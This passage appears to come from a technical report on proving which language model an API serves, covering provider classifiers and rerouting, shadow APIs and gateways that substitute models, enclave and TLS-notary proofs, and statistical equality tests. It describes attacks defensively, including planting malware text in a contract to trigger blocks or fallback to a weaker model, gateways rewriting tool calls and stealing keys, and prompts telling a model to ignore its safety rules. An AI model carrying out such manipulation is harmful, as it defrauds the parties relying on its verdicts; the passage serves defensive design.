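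### The rules now in force

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The classifiers screen for offensive cybersecurity techniques, much of the biology that could be used for good or harm, and a narrow set of frontier-development tasks. The apps now send flagged biology and frontier-development requests to Claude Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and they label the answers. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning outright.

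By default, Anthropic's API blocks a flagged request instead of passing it to another model. The server returns status code 200, which usually means success, along with a stop reason, so a program that checks only the status code would miss the block. Developers can write code that retries with another model, or they can opt in to fallback on Anthropic's servers, which records the switch in the response. If a classifier for biology, frontier development or distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs) stops a request before any output appears, Anthropic still charges for that request, so retrying can cost extra.

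The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. Either party to the escrow contract could use this to interfere. A buyer who wanted to keep the money could put a passage about writing malware into an appendix of the contract. If the classifier blocked every request that contained it, and the program treated a missing verdict as HOLD, the contractor would never get paid. If the builder had turned on fallback, the contractor could plant similar text in the delivery so that a weaker model, which might be easier to fool, would judge it. Builders should test how their program handles a block and decide in advance whether a verdict from the fallback model counts.

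### OpenAI's rerouting of suspected cyber requests

OpenAI had started sending some requests to a weaker model four months earlier. It released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). This was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and routed high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic but warned that the monitors might flag legitimate security work and even work unrelated to security. At first, OpenAI often applied the checks to whole accounts. Users could regain access by verifying their identity.

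Users could notice the rerouting from the API's request logs, which named the model that had responded, or from a message in an early test version of the Codex command-line tool. Rerouting began before other versions displayed the message, though they were due to get it within days. A Hacker News thread titled *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* includes a log entry from February 12 with the model name `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`. One participant complained that the rerouting had come back even after identity verification. The thread is anecdotal evidence, but it fits OpenAI's description.

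Comparing the reported model name with the requested one, the check that exposed the switch at NEAR AI, would also catch this rerouting. But the name in OpenAI's replies isn't backed by attestation, so whoever runs the server could hide a substitution by returning the name the customer expected.

On the API, by contrast, OpenAI may now suspend access to its most cyber-capable models when activity looks suspicious, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. Requests then return an error with the code `cyber_policy`. If the builder has not given each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. For customers whose data it does not retain, it also blocks individual requests, and the error can arrive partway through a reply. A customer can appeal to regain access before a seven-day period ends. An escrow service that used such a model without these identifiers could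 lose access for every client if one contractor delivered something that looked like an attack tool.

OpenAI also notes that the model behind a cyber model alias (a general name that stands for a specific model) can change and depends on the customer's approved access. Two customers who request the same name may therefore get different models. This treats callers unequally, but OpenAI discloses it.

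### Three bugs and some undocumented settings

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three bugs that overlapped in time.

The first bug began on August 5 and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to return to the same server. An agent that repeated a request to check a suspicious answer might therefore have reached the same wrong server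 again.

The other two bugs affected how the servers chose tokens. One sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in the answer to an English question. The other was in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this bug, but Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying cause.

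Anthropic did not swap the model in any of these cases, so a proof of the weights alone would not have revealed the problem. Its own tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If the escrow agent's model replies with a single word, it has no room to recover, and one wrong token could release the money.

Anthropic had the weights, the server logs and many complaints, but it didn't open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations were noisy, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. It fixed the routing bug on September 4, though the fix took longer to reach every platform. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the whole incident as resolved on September 17. A customer who sent only a few requests would have had little chance of finding the cause. The misrouting rate also varied widely by platform,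 peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

In the same postmortem, Anthropic says it never reduces a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Its detailed account of its own failures makes the claim more credible, but outsiders can't check it.

Honest providers also choose settings they don't document. *API-TAIL* mentions that a model developer's own endpoint applied a presence penalty of about 1.5, which makes the model less likely to repeat tokens it has already used. The developer probably meant to improve the answers, but a customer who assumed the model ran without a penalty would have been wrong.

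### Shadow APIs

The strongest evidence of substitution concerns resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services they call shadow APIs, which sell access to closed models without saying where they get it, often in regions that the official provider doesn't serve. They started from the published code of papers at two major AI conferences. Of 92 projects that called a language model's API, 21 used at least one shadow API. By searching for the same web addresses elsewhere, they found 17 such services in 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four had shut down by the time of writing.

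The researchers then tested eight models from each of three popular services between September and December 2025, for a total of 24 endpoints. They mainly used fingerprinting, which means sending chosen questions to an endpoint and finding the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) resembled a different model from the one being sold.

| Model on sale | Closest match | Endpoints |
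|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which skips the long reasoning | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An older release of the same model | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, its successor | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, its larger sibling | 1 |
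| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, its larger sibling | 1 |

In six of the 11 cases, the closest match was a small open model or one without the promised reasoning, which is consistent with a seller trying to save money. In four others, it was a larger or newer model from the same family. The seller might have sent requests for an unavailable model to its successor, or the fingerprint might not distinguish closely related models. In a controlled test with known models, the method wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints serving the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions, so random error is unlikely to explain most of the 11 cases.

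Even a clear mismatch doesn't show which model an endpoint is running. The two GPT-5 endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official API on a test of competition mathematics. A model that small should have done far worse, since the similarly small Qwen2.5-7B solved 3.33% of the problems when Zhang and colleagues ran it on the same test. The fingerprint is better evidence that something differed from the official GPT-5 than that the customer got GLM-4.

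Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, matched its fingerprint at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through the official API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers served the real model with its reasoning turned off or sharply reduced.

### Commercial gateways

Lin, Wan and colleagues tested 10 commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Internet Measurement Conference, 2026). They sent 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography, five times each, for 275 responses per model. They had trained a classifier on answers from the official APIs to recognise each model by features such as the correctness, length and reasoning structure of its answers.

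The classifier recognised GPT-5 in 97.09% of the official API's answers. Of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, five scored between 89% and 97%, and the other four scored 70.91%, 48.00%, 34.91% and 13.09%. A score of 48% doesn't prove that the gateway replaced half of the answers, because a hidden instruction could change the length and style of GPT-5's answers enough to confuse the classifier. Lin and colleagues therefore conclude only that gateways may be sending requests to other models.

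In a memory test with 25-turn conversations, the official GPT-4o recalled the user's details correctly at every checkpoint in all five runs. One gateway's version recalled them in only one run at turn 24 and two at turn 25. The gateway might have used a weaker model or truncated the conversation history without disclosing it. Eight gateways charged what their published prices implied, but one overcharged by 7.6% and another by 62.8%.

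Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models closer to today's in *What the Middleman Delivers*. They examined 20 relays (another word for gateways) that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, using questions that the real models usually answered correctly and cheaper models tended to miss. They flagged seven of the 10 relays that charged less than the official price and two of the 10 that charged the same or more. At one cheap relay, the model sold as Claude Opus 5 answered correctly 41% of the time, compared with 100% for the official API.

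Wu and colleagues also found that four relays returned tool calls when the request had explicitly disabled tools, so an agent's program should enforce its own permissions instead of assuming the reply will comply with them. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. These relays might have added a long hidden prompt, which would break the property of unaltered input, or they might have only inflated the count. At one of the five, account balances confirmed that the customer paid for the extra tokens.

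*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports no confirmed case of harmful content in 3,332 responses to ordinary coding and setup requests. That doesn't rule out malicious routers, because an attacker might wait for a request that involves passwords or tools. According to the paper, other researchers have found routers in real use that manipulate tool calls or steal secrets.

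### Why sellers cheat and what price reveals

A seller can keep the difference in price by answering some requests with a cheaper model while billing for the promised one. Resellers have more reason to do this than model makers, because complaints about bad answers may damage the model maker's name, while an anonymous reseller can close and reopen under a new one. But *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* also lists misconfiguration as a possible cause, so a substitution is not always fraud, and proving fraud would require showing that the seller knew. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that what they call "deceptive model claims" do not establish the operator's intent.

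A service's price is a poor guide to its honesty. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between what a shadow API charged and how much accuracy it lost. One service sold "GPT-5" at the official price although its answers resembled another model's. Wu and colleagues flagged cheap relays more often, but with only 20 services the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Builders have good reason to distrust a large discount, but a normal price doesn't guarantee that a service is honest.

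### What the evidence cannot show

All three reseller studies use the official API as their reference, so they can't detect changes the provider makes to it. Outsiders learn about such changes mostly from the providers' own documents, along with log entries from their servers and complaints about changes large enough to notice.

The hidden safeguards in Fable 5 would have been very hard to find from outside. If they affected 0.03% of traffic, an auditor who sent 1,000 ordinary requests would have had a 26% chance of including at least one affected request (1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰), and would have needed about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance. An affected answer would still have come from a model called Fable 5 and might just have looked mediocre. Asking about AI training would have improved the odds, but the auditor would have had to guess that topic.

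A reseller can also avoid detection by replacing only some of the answers. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that replaced some GPT-6 Astra answers with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Their test flagged 4% of the simulations in which Luna gave a quarter of the answers, and 78% of those in which it gave half. They consider even these detection rates optimistic, because they had picked questions that Luna and other cheap models tended to miss.

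The measured rates also apply only to the services tested, at the time they were tested. None of the studies sampled the market at random. Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model after 11 to 18 days, and seven gained or lost a flag. They didn't repeat the test on the official APIs alone, so they can't tell how many of these changes were noise. A clean result from last month is therefore weak evidence about a request that decides a payment today.

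Blocked requests and occasional bugs are common enough to plan for when an agent calls a large provider directly. None of these sources documents Anthropic or OpenAI secretly serving a cheaper model to save money. This is somewhat reassuring, but customers would find no evidence if a provider did it carefully.

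## Proving which service answered the agent

The escrow agent's record shows the request it sent and the reply it received. The buyer and the contractor also need to know that the reply came from the provider's servers, because the host carries all the agent's traffic and may profit from a different answer. An endpoint proof is evidence that a given text came from a given web service. *πCreds* (2026), which uses such proofs to build digital credentials, points out that the main methods work with ordinary TLS. A builder can therefore add an endpoint proof without the provider's help.

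A recording of the TLS session would not prove which service answered the agent. Brousseau explains in *TLS sessions from within TEEs* that the client and server encrypt their messages with the same session key. The client can therefore encrypt an invented reply that no outsider could tell from a real one. To prevent this, either an attested program must act as the client, or the client must not hold the whole key during the session.

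### Ending the connection inside the enclave

The escrow agent already runs in an enclave, so it can act as the TLS client itself. Brousseau describes how Turnkey, a company that builds infrastructure for cryptocurrency wallets, does this with Nitro Enclaves:

1. The program asks the host to open a plain network connection. The host's relay can only open a connection, read bytes from it and write bytes to it.
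2. The program runs the TLS handshake over this connection, so the session keys never leave the enclave.
3. The program checks the server's certificate, sends its request and decrypts the reply.
4. The program signs the web address, the content and the time with a key that only the enclave application holds.

In the escrow agent, the attested commitment *d* serves the same purpose as step 4, provided it covers the request *q* and the reply *a*. A buyer who has read the source code then knows that *a* came from the provider's web address in answer to *q*. This adds almost no overhead, because the program has to open a TLS connection anyway.

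The proof is only as good as the attestation. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) lists questions that a valid attestation doesn't settle. A matching measurement identifies the program but doesn't show that it is trustworthy, so someone has to read the source code and check that building it produces the same hash. An app that checks the attestation for its user might skip the check without the user noticing. The machine's location also matters, because some attacks require physical access. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, someone with that access can carry out one such attack, TEE.fail, in 15 minutes for 1,000 dollars. An enclave in the host's own office therefore gives weaker evidence than one in a guarded data centre.

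### A TEE proxy for agents outside an enclave

Many agents run on ordinary machines, and their builders may not want to move all the code into an enclave. They can instead put a small relay, called a TEE proxy, in an enclave between the agent and the API. The agent sends its request to the proxy, which opens its own TLS connection to the provider, forwards the request and returns the reply with a signed record of both. According to *πCreds*, this approach began with a system called Town Crier.

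The proxy handles all traffic unencrypted, including the agent's API key, so its TEE has to protect secrets as well as run the right code. *VET Your Agent* treats secrecy as a stronger assumption than correct execution, because some attacks read a TEE's memory without changing how its code runs. The paper recommends TEE proxies mainly for public data such as market prices.

Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency, accepted this trade. It moved its payment checks from a cryptographic method into Nitro Enclaves, which cut the time from about thirty seconds to under one. TLSNotary, which develops a competing method and says it is "not neutral", agrees that the change made payment records harder to forge, because Peer alone had held the old signing key. But it objects that the user's login details now leave the user's device, and says the thirty seconds came from an older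 implementation.

### A web proof

A web proof avoids showing the plaintext to anyone else by splitting the session key between the agent's host and a notary. *πCreds* traces this family to a system called DECO. The best-known implementation is TLSNotary, an open-source protocol from a research lab of the Ethereum Foundation. It works roughly as follows:

1. The host and the notary carry out the TLS handshake together, using multi-party computation, a technique for computing a joint result from secret inputs that the parties never show each other. Each holds a share of the session keys. The provider sees an ordinary connection.
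2. They jointly encrypt the request, and the host sends it.
3. The host commits to the encrypted reply while the notary still withholds its share of the keys. The host therefore can't produce a fake reply under the right key.
4. The notary signs a commitment to the session. It has seen neither the text nor the name of the server.
5. The host shows a verifier the parts it wants to prove and hides others, such as the API key.

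*VET Your Agent* gives an algorithm for the verifier. It relies on two fixed functions: Inject turns the agent's text into a web request, and Parse extracts the answer from the response. The agent's identity document lists a hash of each, along with the notary's public key and the provider's address. Given a claimed output *m*, a request, a response and a proof, the verifier does three things:

1. Check the proof against the notary's key and confirm that the request and response belong to a genuine TLS session with the listed address.
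2. Confirm that they fit the listed Inject and Parse functions.
3. Extract the answer from the response and accept only if it equals *m*.

In the escrow case, *m* is RELEASE or HOLD. If the verifier skipped the check on Inject, the host could send the real API the request "Reply with the word RELEASE" and get a valid proof of the answer. The host could do the same if it were allowed to hide part of the request, so the buyer should let it hide its API key but no part of the prompt.

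The verifier also has to trust the notary that witnessed the session, as TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) stresses. A notary that colludes with the host can sign a conversation that never took place. A verifier can require signatures from several notaries, or the notary can run in a TEE, which protects its signing key while the plaintext stays with the host. In *VET Your Agent*'s tests, running the notary in a TEE increased the time for a 32-message session from 136 to 152 seconds.

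TLSNotary also offers a faster variant, proxy mode, which needs no TEE. According to TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026), the notary forwards and records the encrypted traffic. The host then supplies a zero-knowledge proof (which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it) that the recorded traffic belongs to a real session. In TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), a small request took 1.0 to 1.6 seconds in proxy mode, compared with 3.6 to 14.5 seconds when the notary co-ran the connection. On slow connections, most of that time goes to uploading about 30 megabytes before the handshake starts. In proxy mode, however, someone who hijacks the network route between the notary and the provider could redirect the connection to a fake server.

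The software is still young. As of mid-2026, TLSNotary supported only TLS 1.2, and PSE's roadmap, *TLSNotary*, listed work on TLS 1.3 as paused. The proofs would stop working if a provider disabled TLS 1.2. The project has since released its first beta. According to TLSNotary's *Notary Server (Deprecated)*, it has also shut down its public notary, one of those used in *VET Your Agent*. A builder now has to find an independent party to run a notary, because one controlled by the host proves nothing.

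### What the proofs cost

*VET Your Agent* reports how long a 500-byte request with a one-kilobyte reply took with each method. The last column gives the time for the 32nd message of a conversation.

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web proof, first message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s (+5%) | 3.30 s (+51%) | 7.30 s (3.3×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s (+9%) | 2.46 s (+37%) | 6.61 s (3.7×) |
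| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s (+2%) | 5.34 s (+16%) | 8.86 s (1.9×) |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s (+0%) | 1.33 s (+77%) | 5.94 s (7.9×) |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s (+18%) | 1.59 s (+77%) | 6.03 s (6.7×) |

The paper summarizes this as 1 to 20% for the proxy and 15 to 80% for the first message of a web proof. Its abstract says web proofs take "typically under 3×" the time of a direct call, but by the 32nd message, four of the five models take longer than that. However, these multiples compare a late message with a single direct call. A direct call carrying 31 earlier exchanges would also take longer, so the proof accounts for only part of the slowdown.

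The delay grows because each request to the model repeats the whole conversation, and the notary must process all of it. The delay is proportionally largest for fast models, because less of the setup overlaps with their short computing time. The figures already include an optimisation in which the host prepares a fresh connection for the next message while the current one is in progress. With a single long-lived connection, setup took 9.8 seconds instead of 1.5, and the notary's capacity ran out after six messages. A builder can limit the growth in delay by summarising old parts of the conversation.

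The same paper describes VeriTrade, an agent that trades cryptocurrency and publishes a proof with each decision. It fetches prices and prediction market odds through a TEE proxy because they are public, then calls Claude Haiku 4.5 to make the decision. It uses a web proof for the model call because the call contains an API key and may contain a private prompt. Over 20 runs of each method, a decision took 5.8 seconds on average with the web proof and 4.2 seconds when a TEE proxy also handled the model call, a difference that hardly matters to an agent that trades at intervals.

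Request size is a bigger problem for the escrow agent than speed. The agent makes only one request, but that request contains a contract and software worth $100,000. The self-hosted notaries in *VET Your Agent* handled at most 64 kilobytes in each direction, and the public one accepted only 4 kilobytes of upload. Terminating the TLS connection inside the enclave has no such limit, and the agent's program already runs there.

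### When a gateway sits in between

An endpoint proof identifies the server at the other end of the agent's connection. If the agent uses a gateway, that server belongs to the gateway. The GPT-4o figures in the table, for example, come from calls to a gateway called RedPill, so a proof of one of those calls would show that RedPill answered, but not that OpenAI did.

A malicious gateway can read and change the unencrypted requests and replies that pass through it, and it would only have to change one word to cheat the escrow agent's buyer. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes several attacks. The gateway can rewrite a tool call so that the agent runs the attacker's command, or replace the name of a software package with that of a malicious lookalike. It can wait until a certain keyword or tool appears, so that ordinary testing misses the attack. It can also copy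 passwords and keys without changing anything. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, a study of 428 gateways found nine that inserted malicious tool calls and 18 that misused credentials passing through them.

Xie and colleagues built AEGIS, a gateway that removes this power from its operator. Only the code that processes the text runs in a Nitro Enclave. Accounts, billing and scheduling stay on the operator's ordinary machine.

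1. The operator publishes the enclave's source code and records the release in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed.
2. The client reads and rebuilds the code, and stores the resulting measurement.
3. At the start of a session, a small program on the client's side sends a nonce and checks the enclave's attestation. The document has to contain the stored measurement, the nonce and a hash of the certificate used for this connection. The client sends no text until all of them match.
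4. The enclave asks the operator's machine which account and provider to use. It then looks up the provider's address in a list inside its own measured image, so the operator can't redirect the text elsewhere.
5. The enclave forwards the request body and the reply byte for byte, and tells the operator only the token counts, status and timing.

All four attacks worked on an ordinary gateway and failed against AEGIS. The enclave's relay code is 851 lines, short enough for a client to realistically read. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in a minimal copy to test whether coding agents could help review it. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. This suggests automated review is useful, but a malicious operator would hide a fault more carefully than someone designing a test.

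AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, about 2 of them from the enclave. It added 183 milliseconds to a four-megabyte request. The delay is negligible compared with a model call of a second or more.

AEGIS doesn't hide the length of messages. Its operator can also cut the connection, so the escrow program should still treat a missing reply as HOLD. The enclave accepts any certificate for the provider's name from a recognised authority, so a compromised authority could issue one to an impostor. A builder could make the program accept only the provider's current key, but each routine key change would then break the agent until the builder published a new image.

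AEGIS convinces the client during a live session but produces no receipt that the client can show to others. If the escrow agent used AEGIS, the client's check would have to run inside the escrow enclave, so that the buyer and the contractor could read the check's code and rely on the attestation. Xie and colleagues assume that the provider is honest, so AEGIS removes the need to trust the gateway but not the provider.

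### Responses signed by the provider

A provider could make most of this machinery unnecessary by signing its answers. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way to add signatures to existing APIs. The client includes a nonce in its request and asks for a signature, which it can mark as required so that the server must return an error if it can't supply one. The server hashes the request and the complete response and signs both hashes together. If the response arrives in pieces, a chain of hashes reveals any missing, altered or reordered piece. A trusted gateway that changes a request can sign a receipt linking the old version to the new one.

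Signed responses have been proposed, but no major provider seems to offer them. Guan tested a prototype against a simulated provider, and notes that Zhang and colleagues ended their audit of shadow APIs by calling for official verification endpoints. Xie and colleagues designed AEGIS on the assumption that clients can't count on providers to add such features. A builder should plan without signatures unless the provider's documentation promises them.

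A signature would still be useful in a dispute. The signed response would contain the verdict and, in the usual format, the model's name. If a leak or a court order later showed that a cheaper model had written the verdict, the provider could not deny issuing the false statement. The buyer could prove that the provider issued it without having to trust a notary or an enclave. But a provider can sign any text, including text that a person typed. Guan states that a signature does not prove which weights ran or that there was no hidden prompt, and that a dishonest signer can sign a false record.

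### Old answers, repeated questions and the wrong model

*VET Your Agent* acknowledges that its proofs do not guarantee freshness, so an old proof could be replayed. If the escrow contract pays in two instalments, each for a separate delivery, the contractor could present the approval of the first delivery again to collect the second payment. The builder can prevent this by giving each payment its own nonce, including it in the request, and having the verifier accept each nonce only once. The host must not choose the nonce, because it could try many and keep the one that produced a favourable answer. The nonce could be a random number from the buyer or, as *VET Your Agent* suggests, from a public randomness service.

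A host, like a dishonest provider, can resample selectively, asking the same question repeatedly and revealing only the answer it wants. If each attempt has a 3% chance of returning RELEASE, 99 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one RELEASE. At VeriTrade's 5.8 seconds per decision, those attempts take under ten minutes. The proof of the chosen answer is still valid.

With web proofs, someone has to count the attempts. The notary can't tell on its own which sessions concern the same contract, because it never sees the text. The host could first register a hash of the request with the notary, which would log it and sign only one session for that hash. The verifier would then check that the hash matches the request. If the host abandoned the session after reading the reply, the verdict would have to count as HOLD.

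The escrow program can enforce a single-query limit itself, as long as it keeps a record of the query. Restarting an enclave erases its memory. In the basic design, this also erases the wallet key, so a host that restarts the enclave makes the money it was trying to steal unrecoverable. An ordinary crash would have the same effect, so a builder may find this design too risky. Turnkey's enclaves avoid such losses by rebuilding a permanent key from several shares after each restart. But with that feature, the host could restart the escrow agent after every HOLD and have it query the model again.

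A public record of the query closes this gap. The program creates a random session number at each start and sends nothing to the model until a contract on the blockchain has recorded that number with a hash of the request. The contract accepts one record per delivery and pays only on a verdict from the recorded session. The program has to check the blockchain record for itself, because otherwise the host could show it a fake record, run many sessions in private and record only the one that gave the verdict it wanted. The contractor can still test versions of the delivery on the same model through a separate account, then submit the one most likely to pass.

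IPTF, an Ethereum project on privacy for institutions, warns that a notarised record is still valid if the server supplied false data. If a cheaper model wrote the escrow agent's verdict, the certificate, nonce and query count would still be correct. The program should treat the verdict as HOLD if the reported model name doesn't match the expected one, but if the provider returned a false name, the endpoint proof would simply record it.

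## Testing from outside whether the promised model is served

Even if a provider returns a false model name, anyone with an account can collect the API's answers and compare them with those of a reference model, a trusted copy of the promised model. This is called black-box testing because the tester sees only the API's inputs and outputs. The provider doesn't have to cooperate or even know about the test. The studies of shadow APIs and gateways relied on tests of this kind.

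### The procedure

1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts and fixes the settings, such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer.
2. The auditor sends the prompts to both the API and the reference model and collects the answers.
3. A formula turns the two sets of answers into one number, the test statistic, which grows as the sets become less alike.
4. The auditor flags the API if the statistic exceeds a threshold. To find the threshold, the auditor first runs the test many times on the reference model alone, then picks a value that honest answers exceed only, say, 5% of the time.

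That 5% is the false-alarm rate. The test's power is the probability that it flags an API that does differ. A pass means little if the power is low, and with a fixed number of samples, a stricter limit on false alarms reduces the power. Repeated tests also raise the chance of a false alarm. A builder who tests an honest provider every month at a 5% rate has a 64% chance of at least one in 20 months. An escrow service should therefore repeat a failed test with fresh samples before it freezes money.

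### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this procedure to language model APIs. Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2 · E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

Here *y* and *y*′ are two answers from the reference model, *z* and *z*′ are two answers from the API to the same prompt, and E is an average. The function *k* gives the share of positions at which two answers have the same token. If the API serves the promised model, its answers resemble the reference model's answers as much as they resemble each other, and the terms cancel.

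For example, suppose the escrow agent must give a one-word verdict on a flawed delivery, and the promised model replies RELEASE 3% of the time while the API does so 10% of the time. Two answers from the promised model then agree 94.2% of the time, two from the API 82.0%, and one from each 87.6%. The statistic is 0.942 + 0.820 − 2 × 0.876 = 0.010. Chance alone could produce a value that large with only a few dozen answers, so the test needs a threshold.

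Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia. With 10 answers per passage, the test had a median power of 77.4% against two kinds of change: watermarking, which hides a statistical signature in the text, and quantization, which stores each of the model's weights in fewer bits to save memory and money. That result came from comparing tokens, but many APIs return only text, and changes were harder to detect from characters. For Llama 3.1 8B, the test on characters always caught a 4-bit version but caught an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, barely more than the 5% false-alarm rate.

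In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven deviated from the weights Meta had published. The rule was lenient, since an endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the model. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The results are now out of date, because the models are obsolete and the companies have had two years to change their systems. The tests also didn't establish why the endpoints deviated. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but either a different model or a faulty setting could have caused that.

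A provider could notice someone asking the same question 10 times, because that pattern is unusual. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* avoids this by sending each prompt to the API only once. The auditor takes 100 prompts from real conversations, generates 100 answers to each on a local copy of the model, and scores every answer for how predictable it is. To compute the score, the local model ranks all possible tokens at each position from most to least probable, and the auditor averages the logarithms of the ranks of the answer's tokens.

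The auditor then finds where the API's answer falls among the 100 local ones, as a number *r* between 0 and 1. If the API serves the promised model, *r* is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, so the values from many prompts spread evenly. Another model's answers tend to bunch up. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness:

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎)²

Here *n* is the number of prompts and *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest value. The term (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) is where that value would lie if the values were evenly spread.

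The paper gives each test a single score that summarizes its power across all substitution rates from 0 to 100%. A useless test would score about 0.05 and a perfect one nearly 1. On 4-bit versions of three small open models, the rank test scored 0.39, 0.64 and 0.59, higher than the MMD test each time. It scored between 0.86 and 0.90 when a hidden system prompt told the model to ignore its safety rules. On 8-bit versions, it scored 0.05 for two of the models and 0.13 for the third, and the MMD test did little better.

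Formatting also distorted the rank test's results less. One company's API dropped the space at the start of each answer, and the MMD test flagged the API every time, while the rank test flagged it 19% of the time. Once the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's rate fell to 21%.

### How many samples a test needs

Both tests lose power quickly as a provider replaces fewer of the answers. If a fraction *q* of requests goes to a cheaper model, the distribution of answers moves only a fraction *q* of the way towards that model's. The MMD is a squared distance, so it shrinks to *q*² times its value under full substitution. The random error in the statistic falls in inverse proportion to the number of samples, so the auditor needs about 1/*q*² times as many. The rank test scales the same way, because ω² also sums squared differences.

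If the provider replaces 10% of the answers, the auditor therefore needs 100 times as many samples. Gao and colleagues' test would need 25,000 answers instead of 250, and the Wikipedia audit of their most expensive endpoint would cost 14 dollars instead of 14 cents. If the provider replaces one answer in 10,000, the same audit would cost about 14 million dollars.

A cheaper test is possible if single answers can give the substitute away. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* calls such an answer a "tell". It is one that the promised model would almost never produce. If a fraction *t* of the substitute's answers are tells, an auditor who accepts a probability δ of missing the substitution needs

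*m* = ln(1/δ) / (*q* · *t*)

requests. This grows with 1/*q* instead of 1/*q*². But the formula works only if the promised model's own answers hardly ever look like tells, because otherwise a larger sample would produce false alarms. If the two models are too similar, the cost returns to 1/*q*².

The table compares the two laws with the number of requests needed just to include a substituted answer. The last column assumes that half of the substitute's answers are tells and that the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing the substitute.

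| Fraction substituted (*q*) | Samples for a distribution test, relative to full substitution | Requests for a 95% chance of including one substituted answer | Requests for a test based on tells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 × | 1 | 6 |
| 10% | 100 × | 29 | 60 |
| 1% | 10,000 × | 299 | 600 |
| 0.01% | 100,000,000 × | 29,956 | about 60,000 |

Tells are common when the two models are unrelated. The paper tested 17 models by asking for short random strings of digits, a task on which language models show strong and distinctive patterns. For a typical pair, substitution rates of 5, 10, 20 and 40% took roughly 64, 32, 16 and 8 requests to detect, which fits the 1/*q* law. These figures measure how well the answers separate cheating endpoints from honest ones, without a fixed limit on false alarms. The version meant for real audits sent 80 requests and caught 30% substitution 85% of the time, with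 false alarms in 1.7% of tests. That version excluded 54 of the 272 model pairs, many of them closely related, because they were too hard to tell apart.

A test can detect an altered answer only if its sample includes one. If a provider alters one answer in 10,000 at random, 100 random checks have a 1% chance of including an altered answer (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰). Even an auditor who could recognise every substituted answer and found none in 200 requests could conclude only, with 95% confidence, that the substitution rate is below about 1.5%. If an escrow agent needs a single verdict, a 1.5% chance of the wrong model may be acceptable for a $1,000 contract but not for a $100,000 one.

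### API-TAIL

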